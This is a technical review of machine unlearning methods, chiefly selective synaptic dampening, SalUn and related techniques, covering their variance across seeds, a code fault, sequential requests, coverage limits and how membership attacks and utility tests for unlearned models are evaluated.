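Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20 with 75 different training seeds, keeping the data and recipe the same. They chose five classes to forget from each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every network. They measured accuracy on test images of the retained classes and of the forgotten class.

With the original dampening code and α = 10, retain accuracy had a typical standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across training seeds (an average variance of 120). With random relabelling, which is SalUn's training procedure without the mask, the standard deviation was 0.2 points (a variance of 0.04).

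The variance differed greatly between classes. The ten variances (five classes from each dataset) had a standard deviation of 195, which is more than their mean. Since a variance can't be negative, at least one class must have had a variance above 300, which is a standard deviation of over 17 points.

Repeating the edit on one network doesn't solve the problem. If an experiment uses I trained networks and edits each of them J times, the variance of its average result is

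(V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

where V_train is the variance between networks and V_unlearn is the variance between repeated edits of the same network. For the original code these were about 120 and 40. Editing one network ten times gives a variance of 120 + 4 = 124, so the average could easily be 11 points off. Editing ten networks once each gives (120 + 40)/10 = 16, or 4 points. To estimate average retain accuracy with a 95% confidence interval two points wide, Lanyon and colleagues calculated that dampening would need an average of 494 training seeds. Random relabelling would need one.

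A small test suggests that the problem affects language models as well as image classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU from several seeds and then unlearned 1% of the data. They didn't test dampening, but for some other methods, including gradient ascent, the results from five seeds covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes. Each fine-tuning run took about ten minutes, so testing several seeds would be practical for many published experiments.

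### A fault in the code

Dampening the same network repeatedly should give the same result each time, because the method involves no random choices. Lanyon and colleagues traced the variation between runs to the released code, which averages gradients within a batch before squaring them. For two examples with gradients of +1 and −1, this gives a score of 0 instead of 1. The score therefore depends on which examples share a batch, and these groupings change on every run because the code shuffles the data.

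The researchers corrected the fault in both selective synaptic dampening and its loss-free version, then repeated the experiments. The table gives the spread across training seeds in percentage points, calculated as the square root of each average variance.

| Method | Retain accuracy, whole class | Forget accuracy, whole class | Retain accuracy, subclass | Forget accuracy, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
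| Dampening, original code | 11.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Dampening, corrected | 9.6 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 17.2 |
| Loss-free dampening, original code | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss-free dampening, corrected | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Random relabelling | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

The correction removed all variation between repeated edits of the same network. It also made retain accuracy much more stable across networks for subclasses, but only slightly more stable for whole classes. But forgetting became much less reliable. For whole classes, the variance in forget accuracy rose from 0.119 to 455, so some networks must still have recognised many of the images they were meant to forget. Corrected loss-free dampening did best of the four versions, and on whole classes it was about as stable as random relabelling.

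Lanyon and colleagues kept the old selection threshold, α = 10, after changing the scores, and they say that it still needs tuning. An invented example shows why the threshold may need to change with the scores. A weight has a gradient of 2 on every forget image, and gradients of +1 and −1 equally often on the other 99% of the data. The correct scores are 4 for the forget set and 1.03 for the full data, a ratio of 3.9, so the rule leaves the weight unchanged. When the scores are computed from random batches of 64, the positive and negative gradients mostly cancel in the full data but not in the forget set. The full-data score falls to about 0.016, the ratio rises to about 240, and the rule nearly deletes the weight.

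Correcting the scores can therefore make the same α far stricter. That would explain both the smaller side effects and the incomplete forgetting, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. A fair comparison of the two versions would have to tune α separately for each. (One passage of the paper's appendix swaps the symbols, using λ for the threshold and α for the dampening factor. The settings it lists follow the usual definitions.)

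The correction also takes more computation, because the code must compute a separate gradient for every image. The published time per edit rose from 12 to 373 seconds, though the two figures may not include the same evaluation work.

### Searching for good settings

A poor result may come from poor settings rather than the method itself. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out in *Deep Unlearn* by testing 300 settings for each of 18 unlearning methods. They ran the methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, with ten training seeds for each, and always removed the same random tenth of the training data. The 18 included some methods related to selective synaptic dampening, but not selective synaptic dampening itself.

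Fisher Forgetting failed to produce ten usable networks in any of the nine combinations. Badly chosen settings therefore probably don't fully explain its earlier collapse in Foster and colleagues' comparison. SalUn was in the best-performing group for accuracy in six combinations and in the middle group in three.

A competition entry called Masked Small Gradients ranked joint first for accuracy and joint first for resisting membership inference attacks. It combines gradients from the forget and retain sets, resets the weights for which the result is smallest, and then trains on the retain set while slowing changes to the other weights. It was in the best group for accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100:

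| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% |
| Retrained reference | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 98% | 55% | 54% |
| SalUn | 98% | 49% | 51% |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91% | 38% | 38% |

The top-ranked method reduced test accuracy on this network by 18 points, even with settings from the search, while continuing to train on the retain set reduced it by two. A method's average rank across many tasks is evidently a poor guide to how much damage it will do on a new one.

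The search also scored each trial partly by how closely the network's accuracy matched that of a retrained reference, which a model's owner wouldn't have. Cadet and colleagues found that even with this advantage, and with the settings and data split fixed, how well a method hid forgotten images from the attack varied between seeds and architectures.

### Setting the threshold automatically

The adaptive version of selective synaptic dampening replaces the search with a formula. Schoepf and colleagues fix λ at 1 and choose α so that the edit changes this percentage of the weights:

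log(1 + 100 × forget-set size / full-data size)

With natural logarithms, the rule changes about 0.7% of the weights when the forget set is 1% of the data, and 2.4% when it is 10%. A request ten times as large therefore changes only about 3.5 times as many weights. The reasoning is that similar examples share some of the weights that store them, so removing them together takes fewer changes than removing each one separately. (The published formula for α takes a percentile of F_D/F_f. To match the selection rule it should use F_f/F_D.)

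The formula fixed the problem with the "baby" class on ResNet18. It also made retain accuracy vary much less when removing random images from CIFAR-10. Across different draws of 100 images, the standard deviation was 3.36 points with the hand-picked settings and 0.07 with the automatic ones. This may be because the automatic edit did almost nothing. Average accuracy on the forgotten images was 95.30% both before and after the edit, and the membership inference results barely changed either.

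On some subclasses the automatic version removed too much instead. A Vision Transformer retrained on CIFAR-20 without pictures of babies still gave 93.23% of them the right broad label. The hand-set version scored 94.10%, but the automatic one scored only 40.71%. Its formula uses the size of the forget set but not how well a retrained model would still classify it.

It also can't work when the size of the forget set is unknown. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) consider an attacker who has planted images in the training data, each with a small pattern of white pixels and a false label, so the network learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. The owner has found only some of these images. Retraining without those images is no longer a reliable standard, because the network still learns to give the false label from the undiscovered ones.

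*Potion* changes both the search for settings and the importance score. It searches by measuring how far accuracy falls on the altered images the owner has found, and it deliberately forgets somewhat more than those images require, to allow for those not yet found. The new score reduces the effect of estimation errors. Suppose a weight's forget score is 0.02 and its true full-data score is 0.01, a ratio of 2. If the full-data score is wrongly estimated as 0.001, the ratio becomes 20, and a threshold of 10 selects the weight by mistake.

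The new score measures how a weight affects the length of the network's output vector, where the loss-free score uses the squared length. By the chain rule,

∂(length²)/∂θ_i = 2 × length × ∂(length)/∂θ_i

so the squared version gives an image with an output length of 20 four times the influence of one with a length of 5, if the length changes equally fast for both. Removing the square removes that extra weighting and, in a simulation with random outputs, produced fewer extreme scores.

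In the tests, between 0.2% and 2% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were altered, and the unlearning method was given anywhere from one of the altered images to all of them.

| Method | Share of the attack's effect removed | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the discovered images | 40.68% | – |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41% | 5.68 |
| *Potion* | 93.72% | 1.41 |

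Ordinary dampening sometimes lost as much as 20 points, even though an earlier benchmark had searched for good settings for each case. *Potion* therefore improved both removal and utility, and it reports that either change alone would have beaten the older results. However, the task suits dampening well because all the altered images share one artificial pattern that the network needs for nothing else, whereas it often uses the features of a person or an ordinary class for other purposes too.

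### Larger and repeated requests

The experiments on delivery delays show that the risk can grow with the size of a request. Schoepf and colleagues drew 100 random sets of mislabelled records for each error rate and used the automatic version to forget them. In the largest network, the standard deviation of test accuracy across those sets was 0.09 points when 0.25% of the records were mislabelled, 0.46 points at 5% and 2.03 points at 10%. At 10%, that network lost four points on average, while the smallest lost 0.12 points and the middle one gained slightly, so the size of the request didn't determine the damage by itself.

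Successive requests can do more harm than a single request. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) tests a small convolutional network that forgets nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one after another.

| Requests so far | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, dampened | Accuracy on the latest forgotten class | Accuracy on all forgotten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
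| 1 | 89.2% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 58.3% | 27.9% |
| 7 | 97.1% | 70.9% | 98.2% | 47.4% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 54.3% |

The last two columns are for the dampened network. The retrained network's task gets easier as classes are removed, because there are fewer left to confuse. After nine requests only one class remains, and a network that always predicted it would score 100%. The dampened network scored 56.0% and still correctly classified more than half of the images it was supposed to have forgotten. In Muizz and colleagues' shorter series of five requests, dampening also became unreliable at forgetting, but on CIFAR-20 it did little harm to the retained classes.

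SalUn failed differently in the nine-request test. Its retain accuracy was 94.8% at the end, and its accuracy on each class dropped to zero immediately after the request to forget that class. But by the ninth request the network recognised 78.1% of the images from all the forgotten classes, so it had regained the ability to recognise most of the classes forgotten earlier.

These figures come from a single seed, and the dampening code differed from the original. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* multiplies a selected weight by 1/(1 + λ × F_f/F_D), but this makes little difference. For a ratio of 50 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.0196 instead of 0.02. The listed threshold of 25 is harder to explain, because it is well above the ceiling of 10 for a CIFAR-10 class. Since the first request did remove its class, probably either the scores were not exact or the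 researchers used a different threshold for this network.

### How many possible requests work?

Most experiments test a few classes or random samples, so they don't show whether the method would work for the next request. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests every possible single deletion in a task small enough to allow it.

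The training data contains every combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle", exactly once. The smallest version has four colours and four shapes, which give 16 pairs. The larger versions have eight of each (64 pairs) and 16 of each (256 pairs). A small network learns to give every pair the same probability. If someone deletes "red circle" and retrains, the probability of that pair should fall almost to zero while the others stay equal.

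To test an edit, the researchers draw random pairs from the edited network and count them. With 256 pairs they draw 1,020 samples, so each pair should appear about four times. A pair that appears too rarely counts as deleted. Coverage is the share of pairs that pass two conditions:

- When the request is to delete that pair, the test reports its deletion in at least 90% of trials.
- When the request is to delete any other pair, the test wrongly reports this one as deleted in at most 5% of trials.

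The false-alarm limit applies to each of the other requests separately, so an edit that also suppresses one related pair can fail. The researchers compared 20 configurations, including retraining and a control with no edit. The table gives average coverage over three training seeds.

| Configuration | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No edit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
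| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raising the forget loss while lowering the retain loss | 60.42% | 2.08% | 16.54% |
| The same training with a SalUn-style mask | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best approximate method at that size | 97.92% | 29.17% | 16.54% |

Dampening failed by leaving the network almost unchanged. With 256 pairs, the test reported the requested deletion in 1.83% of trials after dampening and 1.84% with no edit. The collapse on "baby" was the opposite failure, although both experiments used α = 10 and λ = 1.

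One likely reason is that every colour and every shape also appears in other pairs. Perhaps few weights matter ten times as much to "red circle" as to the average pair, because the network also uses them for red squares and blue circles. Having only 16 pairs also makes the threshold stricter. By the earlier formula, a weight's score on one pair must exceed 25 times its retain-set score for the rule to select it. Luo and colleagues computed the squared gradients separately for each pair, so the batching fault doesn't explain the result. But they didn't tune α for this task, and a lower value might have removed more.

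The SalUn-style mask allowed only the top 10% of weights to change, whereas Fan and colleagues usually allowed half to change. With 16 pairs, adding the mask to the same training objective reduced coverage from 60.42% to zero. The experiment did not include a random mask for comparison, so freezing 90% of the network may have caused the drop, rather than choosing the wrong weights.

The low coverage of the other methods depends partly on how long they trained. Most made 80 updates in the main comparison. When the researchers varied the training budget, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs, each after 800 updates. Retraining from scratch also takes 800 updates. The abstract's claim that only retraining covers every target is therefore too strong, but no other method in the results did so in fewer updates than retraining.

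Deleting "red circle" was most likely to suppress other red things and other circles, much as making a model forget one country's capital affects its recall of other capitals. Only 11.8% of the alternative pairs share a colour or a shape with the deleted pair, but after 60 updates they accounted for more than three quarters of the false alarms in the two methods the researchers examined.

The task is far from realistic. It has at most 256 records, each unique, and the network has three small hidden layers and only has to learn which pairs exist. A photograph in CIFAR-10 is one of thousands of similar ones, and a retrained classifier may treat it just as the original did. The zero shows that a method which can forget rockets can't necessarily forget every requested record, but it doesn't estimate how often dampening would fail on photographs or text.

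### Deletions that a test can't see

A low coverage score may also be caused by the test. Luo and colleagues checked this with retrained networks, where they knew the deletion had happened. They counted colours and shapes separately in the same samples, ignoring which colour went with which shape. None of the four tests based on these separate counts covered any pair, at any size. With 256 pairs, counting whole pairs covered all of them, but the separate counts missed them because "red circle" is only one of 16 red pairs and one of 16 circles, so removing it barely changes either total.

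They found similar blind spots with photographs. Using two image datasets, they trained 502 networks, some of them without one chosen photograph, and looked for signs of its absence in the networks' internal features. Many of these deletions went undetected. In the pet photographs, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the test looked beyond the 36 feature directions that the classifier uses for its answers. The deletion of one English cocker spaniel picture was undetectable with those 36 directions but detectable with 256, at a false-alarm rate of 4%. The deletion of an American bulldog picture went undetected however many directions the researchers used. Each case comes from only one network trained without the picture, so another training seed might give a different result.

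Part of the limit is mathematical. Suppose a test computes d features of a model and gives each of n possible deletions its own weighted sum of them. If each sum may respond to any other deletion at most ρ times as strongly as to its own, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

For 256 deletions and ρ = 0.1, the test needs at least 73 features. The separate counts of 16 colours and 16 shapes contain only 30 independent numbers, because each set must add up to the number of samples. With 30 features, no choice of weighted sums gets ρ below 0.17 for all 256 deletions. The sums in the experiment reached ρ = 0.775.

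Requests to delete several records are also harder to test, because a test that responds to the loss of one record may pass even if the others remain. For two-pair requests in the smallest task, the researchers calculated the best possible weighted sum for each request. When the alternatives were deletions of two unrelated pairs, the sum's strongest false response was 14% of its response to the true deletion. This rose to 43% when the alternatives also included deletions of one requested pair and one unrelated pair.

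Increasing the number of samples from 1,020 to 8,192 cut the pair-counting test's coverage from 100% to zero. The test detected every true deletion in the larger sample but raised too many false alarms. A simpler rule, which reports a deletion only if the pair never appears, still covered all 256 pairs.

The network is small enough for the researchers to read off the probability of every pair without sampling, so a blind spot of this kind doesn't explain the zero for dampening. After dampening, the requested pair kept 100.02% of its expected probability on average, compared with 0.03% after retraining.

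## How do outside tests check for damage, and what do they miss?

Selective synaptic dampening, Forsaken and SalUn come with no proof that the model has kept its other abilities, so someone has to test the edited model. Testers can't try every input outside the forget set, so the damage they can find depends on which inputs they choose.

### The usual tests

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
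|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the retain set | Lost answers on data the model should keep | Errors on new examples, damage to small groups |
| Accuracy on new test data | Lost skill at the original task | Other tasks, damage to small groups |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Changes beyond those that deleting the data would cause | Differences in anything the tester didn't compare |
| Membership inference | Signs that an example was in the training data | Lost abilities, traces too faint for the attack |
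| General-ability benchmark | Broad losses across many subjects | Narrow losses |
| Questions close to the forgotten topic | Damage to related knowledge | Damage to distant subjects |

The comparison with a retrained model matters because deleting training data can itself lower accuracy. When Dolgova and Stich retrained a network without half of its couch pictures, it recognised only 49.6% of new couch pictures. If an edited network recognises half of them, the edit has lowered its accuracy on couches no more than retraining would have, even if the original network did better.

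Retraining a large language model is rarely feasible. A tester can still compare the edited model with the original, but can't tell which losses retraining would also have caused.

### Small losses in the average, large losses in one skill

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to 50 skills, and an edit lowers accuracy on one of them from 80% to 40%. The average falls by only 40/50 = 0.8 points. If a report gives only the average, the damage would look minor, even though the model now gets most questions on that skill wrong.

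Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for such losses after four kinds of unlearning, none of which selects weights by importance. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions using them. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. The table compares these grades with accuracy on MMLU, the exam covering many subjects.

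| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Nearby questions graded 1, before | Nearby questions graded 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 0% | 45.7% |
| NPO with training on retained data | 53.5% | 53.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus irrelevant answers) | 53.5% | 51.2% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained outputs | 53.5% | 51.6% | 0% | 75.2% |

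After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, even though its MMLU accuracy had fallen by only about one point.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to write questions that the edited models would answer badly. The model edited with RMU got the lowest grade on 98.7% of these questions, while the original model answered them well. The researchers kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers, so 98.7% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The result does show that a search can find failures that a fixed benchmark misses.

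After unlearning with LLMU, further training on the questions that exposed these failures improved the answers but also brought back harmful ones, in 10% or 90% of cases depending on the training loss. Adding the questions to the retain set and unlearning again kept the harmful answers away, but after three rounds, another search still found many new failures.

Damage tends to be smaller on text less related to the forget set. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made language models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one set at a time, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on passages about other topics. In a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by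 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively, so the loss on other topics was nearly as large as on the same topic.

They also tried to predict the damage before the edit, using only the texts. For a topic that the predictors had never seen, the best one explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. The most useful clue was how far the forgotten texts were in meaning from the texts at risk. (The paper's rank correlations are less consistent. For Llama and one of the methods, it gives at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another.)

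This is better advance warning than importance scores have provided, but the predictors had to be trained on 90 completed runs of the same unlearning method on the same model. Su and colleagues recommend using the predictors to decide what to test first, but say they don't replace testing the edited model.

There are several ways to choose nearby examples for a test:

- Kumaran, Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, select the retained images whose internal features are most similar to those of the forget set.
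- Dolgova and Stich sort retained images by similarity, take one unlearning step on a copy of the network, and see which groups lose the most accuracy.
- *RA$^2$* (2026) uses a test that inserts material about the forgotten topic into an ordinary exam question, then checks whether the model can still answer the original question.

### Weak membership attacks

A membership attack can fail because the model has forgotten the data or because the attack is weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) that the attacks researchers usually run on unlearned models are weak because they apply one rule to every example.

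Suppose networks that never saw image A give its correct label a probability of 95%, and networks that have unlearned it give 90%. For image B, the figures are 40% and 50%. A single rule that treats any probability above 45% as a sign of training separates the two kinds of network for B, but flags A in both. An attacker with a separate rule for each image can recognise unlearning from a lower probability than expected for A and a higher one for B.

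Hayes and colleagues built such an attack. They trained 256 ResNet18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then made each one separately unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, giving 10,240 unlearned networks. For each image, they compared 128 networks that had unlearned it with 128 that were never trained on it. They used the two groups' typical outputs to judge whether another network had unlearned the image or was never trained on it.

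Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After unlearning with the two best methods, the usual attack was right less than 55% of the time, but the image-by-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The ranking of the unlearning methods was similar under both attacks, so the usual attack, which takes less compute, may still be useful for comparing methods.

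The stronger attack also showed that unlearning can make retained images easier to identify as training data, a side effect that accuracy tests can't detect. This happened to more than half of the retained images with each of the two best methods, and to nearly 70% with another. One person's deletion request could therefore reduce the privacy of people whose data stays in the model. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set may cause this by making the network fit those images too closely.

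They found similar weaknesses in tests of language models. They trained Google's PaLM 2 on 300 added examples containing random strings, invented personal details or false answers, then tried to remove one type at a time. The example-by-example attack was still at least 80% accurate on every type except the random strings.

Foster and colleagues tested selective synaptic dampening with a single classifier for all images, and Forsaken's forgetting rate also relies on a single classifier. The low attack results for both methods are therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than they appear. Hayes and colleagues didn't test either method, so we don't know how much a stronger attack would recover.

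The gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller for well-trained models. Hayes and colleagues' networks reached only 73% accuracy on new images, partly because the researchers left out the usual random changes to training images that discourage memorisation. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the attack Hayes and colleagues adapted is much less effective on models trained to avoid overfitting. The examples the attack marked as most vulnerable also changed considerably from run to run.

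### Tests that teach the model

An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge without expressing it, so testers often try to recover it with further training or specially designed prompts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that these tests can give the model the knowledge they are meant to detect.

In one experiment, researchers trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors, then tested it on questions about the other authors. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about them. Its accuracy on the new questions still rose significantly, probably because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves in the same way, the improvement doesn't prove that it had kept the facts it was supposed to forget.

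A prompt can also carry information. One established attack adds 100 optimised tokens to every question in a hazardous-biology test. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prompt can hold up to

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The test has nearly 1,300 questions with four options each, and the attack reached about 55% accuracy. Encoding that many answers takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the prompt has room for them, though this doesn't show that it contains them. Feng and colleagues also found that a prompt can raise scores on a model that hasn't unlearned anything. They optimised a prompt on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had memorised the test, then gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

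Test results also depend on the format of the answer. Under the 100-token attack, an unlearned model chose the correct letter 53.9% of the time but got only 26.3% right when it had to write the answer. Multiple-choice utility tests can therefore miss damage, because a model that still picks the right letter may have lost the ability to explain the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats that match how people will use the model, and stating how much information each attack could have added.

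### Testing the tests

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tests themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on material that included a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good test of forgetting should separate the two groups. They measured how well each test did this by the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

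They then used about 400 unlearned models to check whether each test was robust. A robust test shouldn't start detecting the facts after someone compresses the model. During retraining on the forget set, its score shouldn't rise faster than it would for a model that had never seen the facts.

| Test of forgetting | Separates the two groups | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
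| Truth ratio (compares the probabilities of true and false answers) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Text overlap | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The membership attack separated the groups very well but was much less reliable after compression or retraining. The best test may also depend on the type of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats the comparison on a model that processes images and text, and two measures of text overlap rank first and second. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the comparison to 20 tests and finds that its own new test, based on the model's internal signals, does best.

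All three studies evaluate tests of forgetting. None damages a known ability and checks whether the utility tests detect the loss, so there is much less evidence about how well the utility tests work.

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods, making 27 attempts to find good settings for each. In the table, a higher forgetting score means that less of the forget set remains, and the original model's utility is 1.00.

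| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Raising the forget loss while lowering the retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low value pulls it down sharply. RMU lost 39% of its utility and still almost tied for first place, while NPO kept nearly all of its utility but scored 0.15 because of its poor privacy result. Someone mainly concerned about side effects would rank NPO above RMU. Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

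### Seeing a one-point loss

Even a test of the right ability may have too few questions to detect the damage. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

If the original and edited models answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.8 points, so a real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed. The 0.8-point fall in the average of 50 skills is smaller than that.

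*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. If the edited model loses b correct answers and gains c, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of questions. In both of the made-up cases below, accuracy falls from 80% to 79%.

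| Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Standard error on separate questions | Standard error on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 60 | 50 | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |

In the first case, the one-point loss is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the second case, the loss could still be chance, but the comparison shows that the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right, which isn't visible in the average. Pairing helps most when an edit changes few answers.

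Some of the changes may come from randomness in how a language model generates text. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, on a test of 164 questions, averaging several answers to each question can reduce the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same model as a control, since any difference between them is noise.

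Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there is none. If an edited model loses 50 correct answers on a 1,000-question test and gains 50 others, its score stays the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about two. If it loses five and gains five, the interval is 0.6 points either way. A tester who decided in advance to accept losses of up to one point could pass the second model but not the first.

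### A sound check, in order

1. **Fix the settings on separate data.** The tester should choose the thresholds, the stopping point and the largest acceptable loss before looking at the final test questions. Settings that suit one request can fail badly on another, so the final test should also include requests that played no part in the tuning.
2. **Compare the edited model with both the original and a retrained model.** If retraining is too expensive, a smaller model or a short fine-tuning experiment can provide a reference, though the results may not carry over to the full model.
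3. **Test abilities near to and far from the forget set.** After removing hazardous biology, for example, a tester could ask about ordinary medicine and chemistry, then about history, arithmetic and code. Language models should write some answers as well as choose between options.
4. **Report the worst groups as well as the averages.** Dividing 1,000 questions among 50 skills leaves only 20 each, with a standard error of about nine points at 80% accuracy. By chance, 50 separate checks at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms, so the tester should confirm the worst results with new questions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, shows how much such corrections can matter. In a published MMLU ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction.
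5. **Repeat the test with other training seeds and other requests.** Damage can vary by many points between seeds and between requests. If the owner will apply edits one after another, the test should do so too.

### What remains unknown

Passing all five steps would be good evidence about the kinds of questions and requests tested. For example, if an edited model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen questions that the original answered correctly, its failure rate on similar questions is probably below 1%. This limit doesn't cover languages or skills the test left out, or a deliberate search for failures like the one Ko and colleagues ran.

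People may also use a model for something new after the test, and no test can cover abilities that nobody has yet identified as important.

### Does testing remove the cost advantage?

For small networks, retraining is often simpler than checking each edit this thoroughly. Dolgova and Stich retrained theirs in about 26 minutes, while SalUn took about 6. If the owner of such a network tested SalUn on ten requests with five seeds, they would need to train five original networks, retrain 50 and make 50 edits. At those speeds, the whole check would take about 29 hours. SalUn saves about 20 minutes per request, so the owner would have to process 87 requests to save as much time as the check took.

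However, the owner doesn't need to repeat the full check for every request. Once the owner has established how the method behaves on a type of model and request, each new edit needs only the tests of utility and forgetting, which involve running the model on test questions but no training. A new architecture or an unusual request would still need the full check.

A large language model has many more abilities to test, but testing it on thousands of questions takes far less compute than retraining it, so editing keeps most of its compute advantage.
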